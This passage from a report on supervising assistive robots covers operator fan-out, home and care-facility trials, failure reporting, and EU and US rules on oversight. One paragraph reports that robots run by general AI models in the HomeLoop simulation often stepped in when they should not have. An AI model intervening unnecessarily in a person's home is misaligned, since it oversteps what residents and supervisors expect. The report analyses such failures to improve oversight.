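Olsen and Wood measured fan-out in races with cash prizes, in which eight people each had 18 simulated robots to search a maze. On average, a player kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, and 5.1 of the most capable. With fewer obstacles, the average for the most capable robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1. With a smaller display, which forced players to scroll, it fell to 4.0. The number of robots one person can cover therefore depends on the surroundings and the display as well as on the robots. These robots did not act on people whom the players had to understand, and a robot that stopped did no harm.

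Robots that talk are especially difficult to supervise several at a time, because an operator can schedule a robot's driving but a person who has asked a question expects an immediate answer. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* describes an early system from 2008 in which one operator controlled up to four robots conversing with people. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (2009), Glas, Kanda and colleagues had one operator control four robots that both talked and drove. In *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (2012), the same group identifies listening to several interactions at once as a central problem. An operator can glance at four video feeds in turn, but four voices talking at once quickly become unintelligible.

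The acceptable level of performance also has to suit the setting. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011) calculated fan-out for shopping-mall robots from customer satisfaction. In a care home, the calculation would have to use the recipient's safety and distress, and fan-out would probably be lower.

*Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-day field trial at an Osaka aquarium in 2021. Two booths each had two small robots that asked visitors what they had enjoyed. One operator covered both booths and took over to recommend a souvenir. On 194 occasions when both booths were busy, she completed the recommendation at one of them. She managed to start the recommendation at the other booth on 148 of those occasions (76 percent). Network faults caused some of the failures, and in others she could not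 start the second conversation soon enough after the first.

When the operator could not join a conversation, the robots made the recommendation themselves, so the visitor lost very little. Missing one call in four would be unacceptable if residents were calling for help, and she was covering only two booths. At one point she had nine seconds between conversations, too little time to read up on the next visitor. The robots helped by summarising the visitor's preferences aloud to each other before she joined. Sakai and colleagues did not measure her fatigue.

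In *I am both here and there* (2023), disabled workers in a café each controlled two robots, one of which could greet customers at the entrance while the other talked at a table. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a system in which the operator speaks through one robot and can ask for support from a second, which then joins in autonomously, to keep the operator's mental load acceptable. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) reports that fewer users had a poor impression of the system when an operator rescued faltering conversations. However, the same operator handled every session, knew the aim of the experiment, and supervised only one conversation at a time.

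Robots that handle objects may need less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with a single robot that ten robots practising tasks such as handling a test tube would keep one operator busy for 9 to 31 percent of the time. The paper warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait for help. Such figures do not carry over to robots that act on people, because a test tube can stay where it is until the operator is free, while a person may not be able to wait.

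### What might help

Reducing the number of calls or suggestions can shorten waits considerably. If each of the six robots in the example called every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the average wait would fall by more than half, from nearly three minutes to about 1 minute 17 seconds. Letting supervisors set how often a robot makes suggestions would be a simple way to reduce the number. Software that filters alerts can also help, but it may remove some that matter.

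Rotation has better experimental support. Mackworth's observers did not get worse when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. A support centre could copy this for night shifts, but each new supervisor would have to work out what every robot is doing. Having the outgoing and incoming supervisors watch together for a few minutes would reduce the risk at handover. Rotation is less suitable for a child in therapy, because the child may need the supervisor to be familiar more than they need the supervisor to be alert.

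Practice can address both inattention and loss of skill. Mackworth found that performance held up when observers learned at once whether they had caught or missed a signal. Supervisors of real systems seldom get this feedback, because nobody tells them about the faults they miss. Planted faults can provide it, and they also give remote operators a reason to steer the robot by hand. None of the experiments measured how much practice a nurse or therapist would need, so a service would have to start with a guess, such as one test a week, and adjust it based on the results.

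Pairing supervisors can shorten the queue. If two supervisors who each cover three robots share the calls from all six, the average wait falls from 45 seconds to 17, because one can help while the other is busy. But each then has to know six recipients instead of three. Sakai and colleagues suggest a related queueing formula, Erlang C, which call centres use to decide how many people they need.

Two people watching the same robot may not catch many more faults than one. If each independently missed 20 percent of faults, both would miss only 4 percent, but each may relax because the other is watching. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were no better than individuals at avoiding mistakes caused by faulty automation. Giving each person a different job is therefore safer. In a therapy session, one adult could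 watch only the child while the other watches the robot and its screen, and either could press stop without asking the other.

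## Failures reported in trials of assistive robots

A service needs to know which faults occur on their own before it can plant realistic ones. Trials in homes and care facilities are the best source, although most were designed mainly to test whether the robot was useful and whether people liked it. In several of these trials, the person living with the robot noticed a fault before any supervisor did.

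### Five trials outside the laboratory

In 2014 and 2015, a European project called STRANDS ran a wheeled robot at Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care facility for older people in Vienna. The robot guided visitors, displayed the news and the daily menu, and joined in walking therapy. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, measured how long the robot ran before it broke down completely or needed an unplanned repair by an expert. In 2014, 18 runs covered about 21 days, an average of 28 hours each. In 2015, after the engineers made the software more robust, five runs covered 27 days, an average of about five and a half days each.

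Smaller failures were much more common. In 2015 the Vienna robot and a second one in a British office building made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation problems, and 900 succeeded. One incident could involve many attempts. If something pressed the robot's bumper, a cut-off disabled the motors, and the robot had to ask people nearby to push it clear.

Hobbit, a robot 125 cm tall with one arm, lived with 18 people aged 75 or over in Austria, Greece and Sweden in 2015, for about three weeks each. They all lived alone. They could phone a contact person at any hour, and engineers visited if the hardware failed. Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, lists how many days each function worked. Added up over the 268 days on which the robots were in use, the figures for four of them are:

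| Function | Worked fully | Worked partly | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | 208 days | 39 days | 21 days |
| Emergency function | 155 days | 82 days | 31 days |
| Go to a place | 183 days | 61 days | 24 days |
| Pick up an object | 14 days | 87 days | 167 days |

The function people valued most was picking things up from the floor, but it hardly ever worked properly. The stop command and the emergency function matter more for safety. The emergency function was down on 31 days, and anyone who fell on one of those days would have needed another way to call for help.

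The MoveCare trial ran from September 2019 to April 2020 in apartments in Milan, Italy, and Badajoz, Spain. Each apartment had an older person living alone and a Giraff-X robot, which would look for the person and then give a reminder, ask a question or ask them to weigh themselves. Technicians and caregivers could follow each robot on a web page and replay what it had done. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) analyses data from ten homes, where the system requested 1,539 of these tasks. The robots completed 1,130, failed at 177 and did not carry out the other 232, for example because the person was out or the internet was down. They also lost track of their position 455 times, or about once every 30 metres.

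Robots that feed people have mostly stayed in laboratories. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes an exception. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), six people with motor impairments each used this robotic arm to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room in 2024. One of them then used it at home for ten meals over five days. ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports that the robot was about 80 percent accurate in the first study. It also mentions two problems that are easy to miss in a laboratory: a robot heavy enough to tip over a table, and lighting that interferes with face recognition.

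In *Co-STAR* (2026), the most recent of the five trials, nine people each had a robot at home for a week. The robot led cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of conversation and mental exercises for people with dementia. Participants completed 31 sessions, about half of the 63 expected. Technical failures such as power cuts and unstable internet connections caused eight of the missed sessions.

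A dash in this table means that there is no comparable figure.

| | STRANDS, Vienna | Hobbit | MoveCare | Washington feeding robot | Co-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One care facility | Private homes | Private homes | Campus rooms, then one home | Private homes |
| Recipients | — | 18 | 14, with results for 10 | 6, one of them also at home | 9 |
| Duration | 48 days in total | About 3 weeks each | 132 robot-weeks | One meal each, then 10 meals | 1 week each |
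| Supervisor | — | Contact person by phone, day and night | Technicians and caregivers, online | — | — |
| Failures | 23 separate runs needed | Pick-up fully working on 14 of 268 days | 177 of 1,307 attempted tasks | About 20% (from the accuracy figure) | 8 sessions missed |
| Who noticed first | For navigation, the robot | Often the user | Often the user | — | — |
| Time to recover | — | — | About 2.5 hours in one case, 2 weeks for a replacement robot | — | — |
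| Visits | — | Yes, number unknown | At least 3, to replace robots | — | — |

Supervisors need the recovery times most, but that row of the table has the most gaps. Without recovery times, nobody can compare intervention latency with time to harm. The failure counts also measure different things, so readers can't use the table to rank the robots.

### A false alarm at midnight

The best-documented failure happened to a man in Milan at the start of the MoveCare trial. The robot, Giraff-X, was not supposed to move at night unless somebody called for help.

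| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Midnight | A microphone wrongly detects a call for help, and the robot starts looking for the man |
| Over the next half hour | The robot searches the apartment but can't reach him, because he is asleep behind a closed bedroom door |
| About 12:30 | A half-closed door traps the robot on its way back to the charger. It asks aloud for help and wakes him. He cancels the task and goes back to bed |
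| About 2:30 | The robot, still stuck and with its battery nearly empty, wakes him again. He takes it back to the charger |
| Morning | He contacts the technicians, who replay the night's events and explain them to him |
| The following days | The technicians change the system to prevent a repeat |

The man was the first to notice the fault, and he fixed it himself. The monitoring system had recorded everything, but the technicians learned of the problem only when he contacted them, so the system provided no live supervision during those hours.

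The error would have been far more serious if the call for help had been real. In the procedure Luperto and colleagues describe, the robot finds the person and confirms the request, and then a phone call alerts a caregiver. A man lying injured behind a closed door could not have confirmed the request. It would be safer to alert a caregiver if the robot can't find the person within a couple of minutes, even though this would sometimes wake the caregiver unnecessarily.

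The engineers had tested their response to a false call, an unreachable user and a night-time event separately, but the three never occurred together in their earlier tests. Those tests included nine days in a real apartment, where 3 of 116 tasks failed and needed manual recovery. In the trial, about 14 percent of attempted tasks failed. The two definitions of failure may differ slightly, but the good result over nine days was a poor guide to performance over several months.

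### What a supervisor could have caught

People caught faults in time when they were next to the robot. In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026), a robot led older people through physical tests. It once failed to say "You can start" before a test of standing up from a chair, so the therapist in the room gave the signal. Somebody eating with a feeding robot can see immediately that the fork has come up empty.

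Remote supervisors tended to learn of failures late. Another MoveCare participant came home after a few days away to find her robot switched off in the middle of a room. It had lost contact with its charger, failed to dock again in the dark and shut down to protect its battery. In Spain, one participant dropped out because the system did not work, and the researchers discovered only later that a poor internet connection was the cause. A bad connection is especially awkward for remote supervision because it disables the robot and also keeps evidence of the failure from reaching supervisors. An alarm for missing data, like the one suggested for a parent's glucose app, would have alerted the technicians in both cases.

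Some faults did not show up on the supervisor's screen. The MoveCare map displayed the robot's own estimate of its position, so a lost robot could appear in the wrong room just when a technician needed to know where it was.

The logs could also record a success when the person was having a bad experience. Luperto and colleagues reported that once the robot had found the user, it got an answer in 98 percent of its conversations. Yet users complained of long pauses, and gave a median score of 2 out of 5 when asked whether the robot replied without delay. Some also phoned to say that the robot had gone insane, after it asked them questions such as what the person next to them on the bus had been wearing. The robot was working as designed, since clinicians had requested these questions as a memory check.

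Other failures came from the interface or from the act of supervising. People reaching for Hobbit's touchscreen often triggered its gesture command for "come closer". The fitness programme caused more trouble because the robot mistook some of the exercises for the emergency gesture, which was crossed hands. These mistakes and errors in fall detection contributed to the 555 emergency alarms the robots raised, roughly two for each day of use. Users raised another 94. No real emergency occurred in any of the homes. A relative who had to answer every alarm would soon have stopped taking them seriously.

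In Milan, the man whose robot had woken him was nervous about it. A few days later he reported that it was standing motionless in the middle of the room. The robot had stopped because he was watching it from a spot directly in its path. Technicians could solve this problem by phone, and several other users were also blocking their robots' paths while watching them.

This kind of help depends on the user's abilities. When Giraff-X lost its position, it usually could not recover alone and had to ask the user for help. The trial admitted only people without cognitive impairment, so they could generally follow the robot's instructions. Each robot got lost about 3.4 times a week on average. At that rate, a support centre responsible for 100 robots would have to deal with about 49 lost robots a day if the users couldn't help. An operator can steer a robot out of some of these situations, as in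 the takeovers described earlier, but can't open a door or lift a chair remotely.

### What has changed in the robots

Hobbit and the Vienna robot belong to an earlier generation. Speech recognition failed most of the time for most Hobbit users, who used the touchscreen instead. By contrast, sessions with the robot in *Co-STAR* lasted 33 minutes on average. Conversation also improved during the project described in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024). Patients in the first round of hospital tests were frustrated by what the robot could talk about and how badly it understood them. The engineers then worked on both problems, and the second round went better.

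Feeding robots have become easier to adapt. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) mentions a speech interface built on a language model, which 11 older adults used to control a commercial feeding robot. Another system lets people create their own gestures for controlling the robot, and two people tried it at home for five days. The tests were small, but both systems give the person being fed more ways to correct the robot.

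Problems with internet connections have declined much less. They interfered with Hobbit's entertainment functions in 2015, ruined MoveCare for two participants in 2019 and 2020, and were still causing people to lose therapy sessions in 2026. Anyone installing a supervised robot in a home should first test the connection for about a week and find out what the robot does without it.

Older robots mostly failed by not moving, not hearing or not finding someone. Newer robots run by general AI models can decide for themselves when to step in, and may do so when they shouldn't. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested such models in a simulated house with simplified residents. Unnecessary interventions were more common overall than missed ones, although one model, Gemma, often failed to act when needed. Gemma handled 71 percent of household hazards correctly in the main simulated house but only 47 percent in ten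 others. No real residents took part, so these figures do not predict an accident rate, but they suggest that a robot that has performed well in one home needs closer supervision when it moves to another.

### Injuries in official records

Trials are too small to say much about rare injuries. Luperto and colleagues report that the MoveCare robots never collided with a user or damaged any furniture during 488 hours of movement. If collisions happen at random, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

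3.0 / 488 ≈ 0.006 collisions per hour

Each robot moved for about 3.7 hours a week, or 192 hours a year, so the result doesn't rule out about one collision per robot per year. That rate might be tolerable if the robot bumps into a sofa, but not if it knocks over a woman with osteoporosis.

Official databases cover far more use than trials do. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. The injury counts in the insulin pump recalls described earlier are one example, but pumps don't move around a home, so these counts can't replace the missing figures for care robots.

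The largest set of reports on robots that touch patients concerns teleoperated surgery. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In about 7 percent of the reports, the surgical team had to finish the operation without the robot. This form of human takeover works because a trained team is already with the patient.

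Readers can't judge how dangerous a device is from these numbers without knowing how much people used it. Ten injuries in 10,000 hours of use would be an alarming rate, a hundred times higher than ten in a million hours. Alemzadeh and colleagues had figures for the number of robotic operations, so they could estimate a rate of about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. A similar estimate for a home robot would require its hours of movement or the number of times it lifted somebody, and manufacturers rarely publish either.

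Even a rate per hour would be uncertain. Hospitals and families don't report every event, two people may report the same one, and news coverage can prompt many reports about old cases. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the injury. Companion robots sold as household products are usually not medical devices, so a fall over one may never enter the database, and a lack of reports about them is poor evidence that they are safe.

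In 2018 an inquest in Newcastle, England, examined the death of a 69-year-old man after a heart valve operation with a surgical robot. Two experts who were there to guide the surgeon had left before the operation ended. The coroner found that the man would probably have survived conventional surgery. A database entry that recorded only a death during robotic surgery would have omitted the experts' early departure, which is the most useful detail for anyone who organises supervision.

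### Why trials look better than everyday use

Many assistive robots are never tested in ordinary homes. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023) reviewed 20 projects and found that researchers had tested the robots mainly in realistic experimental set-ups, field experiments or test homes, not as part of a care service. When researchers run trials in real homes, they select both the participants and the homes. MoveCare excluded apartments with pets, rugs or stairs. Hobbit's researchers recruited people with impaired sight, hearing or mobility, but not people with advanced dementia, and they sometimes removed carpets and mirrors before the robot arrived.

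Trial participants also get support that few customers will have, such as a contact person who answers at night and knows which engineer to call. Gross (2019) describes a field study closer to normal use, in which 20 older people in Erfurt, Germany, each lived with a robot for a week without anyone there to supervise or support them. But a rare combination of events like the one in Milan is unlikely to occur in a week.

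Trial results may leave out the people for whom a robot fails most badly. Luperto and colleagues excluded four of their 14 participants because the data from their homes were not comparable with the rest. Two had internet connections too poor for the robot, one was a 92-year-old who kept the system switched off, and one lived in a facility whose managers turned the robot off during the COVID-19 lockdown. A care provider would want to know that poor connections made the robot fail in two of 14 homes, but the success rate does not include those failures. The hospital study in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* had a similar problem with patients who refused to interact with the robot at all, some because of its size.

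A trial's definitions can also hide failures. MoveCare's reported success rate of 86 percent leaves out the 232 tasks that the robots did not carry out. If we include them, the robots completed 73 percent of the tasks the system requested. The three robots that broke down were each out of service for about two weeks, and the researchers did not count that time. The reported length of the trial also varies between publications. Luperto and colleagues give 132 weeks for the ten homes; Luperto, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *What is my robot doing?*, give more than 180 weeks for 13 robots; and Luperto (2022) gives more than 300 weeks, including use of the system without a robot. All three may be correct, but the number of failures per week depends on which one is used.

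The Hobbit results give the percentage of days on which each function was "fully working", but they count a day of partial function as half a day. The emergency function therefore scores 73 percent, although it worked fully on only 58 percent of days. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) reports that picking up objects worked without difficulty 18 percent of the time, but Bajones's daily figures give about 5 percent.

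STRANDS counted a run as continuous even if people nearby had to push the robot free, as long as the robot didn't need an expert's help. This is a sensible measure of how robust the software is, but it is less helpful for estimating how often a nurse would have to leave a patient to free the robot.

The conclusion of *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports 70 "non-anomalous" feedings over three days in the home of a man with severe motor impairments. A supervisor would also need to know how many feedings did not go normally.

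Satisfaction ratings can't fill these gaps. The man in Milan gave the robot the top rating for how safe he felt while it moved, even after it had woken him twice in one night. He may well have meant it, because the technicians had explained what went wrong. But Bajones cites research in which older people tended to praise the developers of a prototype and blame themselves when they could not use it. Some Hobbit users were unsure whether they had made a mistake when the robot ignored them, and people who blame themselves for a fault are unlikely to report it.

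### What a useful failure report would contain

Researchers already collect much of the necessary information. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging successful docking, false speech activations and alert rates. Supervisors need these figures together with a record of what people did about each failure. For the whole trial, the report should give:

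- the number of people invited, and how many refused, were excluded or dropped out, with reasons
- the hours the robot was switched on, the hours it was moving and the number of tasks it attempted
- the time it was out of service, including repairs
- the hours during which somebody was actually watching, as opposed to being available by phone
- every occasion on which a person helped the robot, including a nurse who pushed it away from a wall

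Each failure then needs its own short entry. For the night in Milan, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault began | Midnight, false call for help |
| First noticed | About 12:30, by the recipient |
| Supervisor informed | In the morning, by the recipient |
| Robot recovered | About 2:30, by the recipient |
| Visit needed | No |
| Effect on the recipient | Woken twice, felt less safe for some days |
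| Worst likely outcome | A real call for help goes unanswered |
| Change made | New safeguards against unwanted activity at night |

The line for the worst likely outcome helps other teams recognise a nuisance as a near miss and learn from it. Someone outside the development team should fill it in, because engineers who know why a fault was harmless this time may underestimate what it could do in another home. Researchers should also publish the entries for people whose data they exclude from the main analysis. In MoveCare, a care provider could have learned more from the two homes with bad internet than from several of the homes where the robot worked.

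## What laws and technical standards require of supervision

In the MoveCare trial, technicians learned about a trapped robot only when the man it had woken contacted them. From January 2027, EU law will require some mobile robots to alert a supervisor to such problems. Other rules on supervision start later or cover only certain products. Which rules apply depends largely on whether the maker sells a system as a medical device, a machine or a household appliance.

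### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

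According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- **Understand and monitor it.** They must know its abilities and limits well enough to detect malfunctions. A therapist would need to know, for example, that a robot's speech recogniser often misses a quiet "stop".
- **Stay aware of automation bias,** the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it.
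- **Interpret the output correctly.** An "engagement" score may only measure where a child is looking.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output,** or decide not to use the system at all.
- **Intervene or stop it,** using a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or bodies, so one overseer is enough for a care robot.

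The list covers most of the five conditions of control but omits time. A maker could meet every item with a stop button that takes effect after the recipient is hurt, unless a court or regulator reads a time limit into the word "effectively". Awareness of automation bias is also hard to verify, since radiologists who have been told that AI can be wrong may still not notice when it is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is about this kind of problem.

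Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

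A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A care robot that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without complying with Article 14. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

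### Which care systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the official guidance on how the AI Act and medical device law apply together. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under the Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if an independent body must assess the device before sale. A closed-loop insulin system needs this assessment because EU medical device law places it in class III, the highest risk class. It is therefore high-risk if its controller counts as AI, but a controller that follows a simple fixed formula may not count.

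Annex III also covers software that recognises emotions from a person's face, voice or body. A therapy robot that uses such software can be high-risk even if it is not a medical device. The AI Act bans the software in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

Companion chatbots are not on the list of high-risk uses, even when their users are young or lonely. Unless a chatbot is a medical device or has another high-risk use, its maker mainly has to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine.

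| System | Main EU rule on supervision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump with an AI controller | Article 14 of the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that infers a child's emotions from their face | Article 14 of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Non-medical robot that drives around a care home | Supervisory function under the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| The same kind of robot, made for private homes | Possibly none, if it counts as a household appliance | — |
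| Companion chatbot, not a medical device | None, but users must know that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |

### The supervisory function for mobile robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is more specific about live supervision. It applies from 20 January 2027, not 14 January as first published, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

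The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information and alerts remotely and give limited orders. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the function must meet these conditions:

1. It gives her a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is.
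2. It alerts her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention.
3. It allows her only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
4. It accepts these orders only while she can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working.
5. If the function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

The MoveCare map could show a lost robot in the wrong room, so it would probably fail the first condition. Under the fourth condition, a supervisor can't restart a robot in a bedroom if the resident has put a towel over the camera. This protects the resident's privacy, but read literally, the condition also prevents the supervisor from stopping the robot remotely, so the resident or a nurse needs a stop button on the robot.

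An operator who steers a robot's arm to pick up a mug does more than the supervisory function allows. The regulation treats a person who guides a machine's movement by remote control as a "driver". A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. A support centre that both monitors and steers robots would have to meet both sets of rules.

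The Machinery Regulation also limits how much a manufacturer can leave to the supervisor. An autonomous machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's commands. It must either work in an enclosed zone or detect nearby people and obstacles. A lost connection must not create a hazard or make the machine drop what it is holding. An emergency stop can back up other protective measures but cannot replace them.

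Makers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits the research on vigilance well. But the regulation sets no maximum response time and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a support centre with one supervisor for 40 robots could formally comply.

### Machine, appliance or medical device

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. The exclusion clearly covers robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear whether it covers a humanoid such as NEO, since NEO could lift a pan of boiling water or bump into a frail owner. If NEO is excluded, the supervisory function is not compulsory in a private home, even though the person living there may have nobody else to help.

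A robot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. Medical device law then takes precedence over machinery law wherever it covers a risk more specifically. Where machinery requirements are more specific, medical device law requires the robot to meet them too, so a medical robot that drives itself around a ward may still need a supervisory function.

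The Digital Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct effect on machines that are not medical devices. The European Commission must instead add equivalent design requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, mobile robots will therefore need a supervisory function but will not have to meet these additional AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

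The provisions that the Commission must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, which requires organisations to assign competent people to oversight. A care home will therefore have that duty under the AI Act for a high-risk medical robot but may not have it for a non-medical one, even if both robots move among the same residents. EU countries could close this gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them set their own rules to protect people while machines are in use.

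### Standards for handover, alarms and fallback

Laws set the goals, and technical standards describe how engineers can reach them. Standards are usually voluntary, but following one is the easiest way to show that a product is safe enough to sell.

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things or do other tasks around people, robots that physically support a person's movement, and robots that carry people. It does not cover medical devices. ISO's revision extends the scope to service robots in general, so buyers should ask which edition a certificate refers to.

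The 2014 edition addresses handover by distinguishing autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes and setting requirements for manual controls. Its fallbacks are protective stops and limits on speed, force and working area. It also treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard, and requires the maker to make decisions more reliable or limit the harm they can do. It covers alarms in much less detail than medical standards do, which is a weakness when nobody is watching the robot.

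IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical devices that adjust treatment according to the patient's readings, such as a ventilator that changes its settings when blood oxygen falls. The maker has to define a fallback mode for when automatic control can't continue, and the device has to alert the user when it enters that mode. The device must also display and record the values the controller is using, so a nurse who takes over can see what the controller was doing.

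The standard lets the maker choose the fallback, because no single fallback suits every device. A preset dose suits an insulin pump, but a pump that delivers a sedative may be safer if it stops. The Tandem pump faults show why the fallback needs as much testing as the controller.

The FDA published guidance on the same kind of device in 2023, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. It recommends that makers plan how a device enters and leaves automatic mode, how it tells the user about the change and what it falls back to. It also warns that users can become complacent, lose track of the patient's condition or lose the skill to treat the patient manually. The recommendations are not binding, but a company that does not follow them must satisfy the FDA another way.

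A maker could also state how long the fallback stays safe without help, for example "two hours at the preset dose", so that a family can work out whether anyone could arrive in time.

### US state laws on chatbots

American states instead regulate particular uses of AI. This table describes the enacted versions of laws from 2025.

| State | Type of rule | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Ban, with professional review for some uses | AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts |
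| Nevada | Ban, with professional review for some uses | Companies may not offer AI that is programmed to provide mental health care, or advertise it as able to. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but must check the results |
| Utah | Disclosure and privacy | A mental health chatbot must identify itself as AI, and its supplier may not sell users' health information. A supplier gains some legal protection if it has a safety policy that involves licensed therapists |
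| California | Duty to refer in a crisis | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal users that refers them to crisis services. Users known to be minors also get a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| New York | Duty to refer in a crisis | AI companions must be able to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services |

The Illinois ban prohibits a licensed therapist from letting AI communicate therapeutically with a client, even if she reads every message as it appears. The law might therefore prevent a service that humans supervise closely, such as Therabot during its trial, while people in Illinois can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot that nobody supervises. Supporters could reply that a ban is easier to enforce than a standard of supervision, and that nobody has shown how many dangerous replies supervisors miss.

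Professional review puts a human in the loop, but only for the documents or decisions that the law names. Intervention latency is not a problem when a therapist can spend an afternoon reviewing a treatment plan, but this kind of review does not help in a live conversation.

A duty to refer does not require a live supervisor. Software can comply by displaying a crisis line's number, even if the user closes the window and nobody learns of the crisis. This is better than no referral, and software can do it at any hour. But a 13-year-old who is too frightened to phone a stranger may need an adult to contact her, which these laws do not require.

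### A feeding robot in a care home

Suppose a care home in the EU buys a feeding robot in late 2028 for a man with a severe tremor. The robot uses cameras to locate his mouth and software to determine when to offer the next spoonful. The maker sells the robot to compensate for a disability, so it is a medical device.

Whether Articles 14 and 26 apply then depends on the robot's risk class. If the robot only moves food, it may belong to class I, the lowest, and its maker can usually certify it without an independent body. Its AI is then not high-risk, and neither article applies. If it also monitors the man's swallowing and adjusts the meal accordingly, it may belong to a higher class that needs an independent assessment, and both articles would apply, although he could choke while using either robot. The machinery rules would not add a requirement for a supervisory function, because the arm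 stays on the table.

For the higher class, the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the care home has to do. The Austrian regulator's page, RTR's *Deployer obligations*, summarises the split: the maker provides the tools for oversight, and the organisation using the system assigns suitable people. In practice, the duties might look like this:

| | Maker | Care home | Carer at the table |
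|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first meal | Builds in a stop that leaves him safe, and explains the robot's limits | Chooses carers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Learns to use the robot and practises stopping it |
| During meals | Collects data on how the robot performs | Monitors its use according to the instructions | Watches him, stops the robot if necessary and helps if he chokes |
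| After a serious fault | Investigates, reports to the authorities and corrects the fault | Suspends use if the robot presents a risk, informs the maker and authorities, and keeps the logs for at least six months | Tells the care home what happened |

The carer's duties come from her job, her profession and ordinary negligence law. The AI Act places its obligations on the system's maker and the care home, not on an employee who oversees the system.

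If the robot keeps pushing the spoon forward after the man turns away, the maker is probably the first at fault. If the robot worked as described but the home told one carer to supervise six residents in two rooms, the home bears much of the responsibility. If the carer had the time and training but left to make a private phone call, she is partly responsible. Often more than one of these is true, and the logs may be the only way to find out which.

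The maker of the class I robot must still comply with medical device law, and the care home still owes its residents reasonable care. The home must also help its staff understand AI, but since the Digital Omnibus it does not have to guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level. If the man's daughter runs the robot in her own kitchen, she has no duties under the AI Act, because the law exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That exemption is sensible, since fining her would protect nobody, but it makes her father's safety depend even more on the robot's design.

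### Can the supervisor end up taking the blame?

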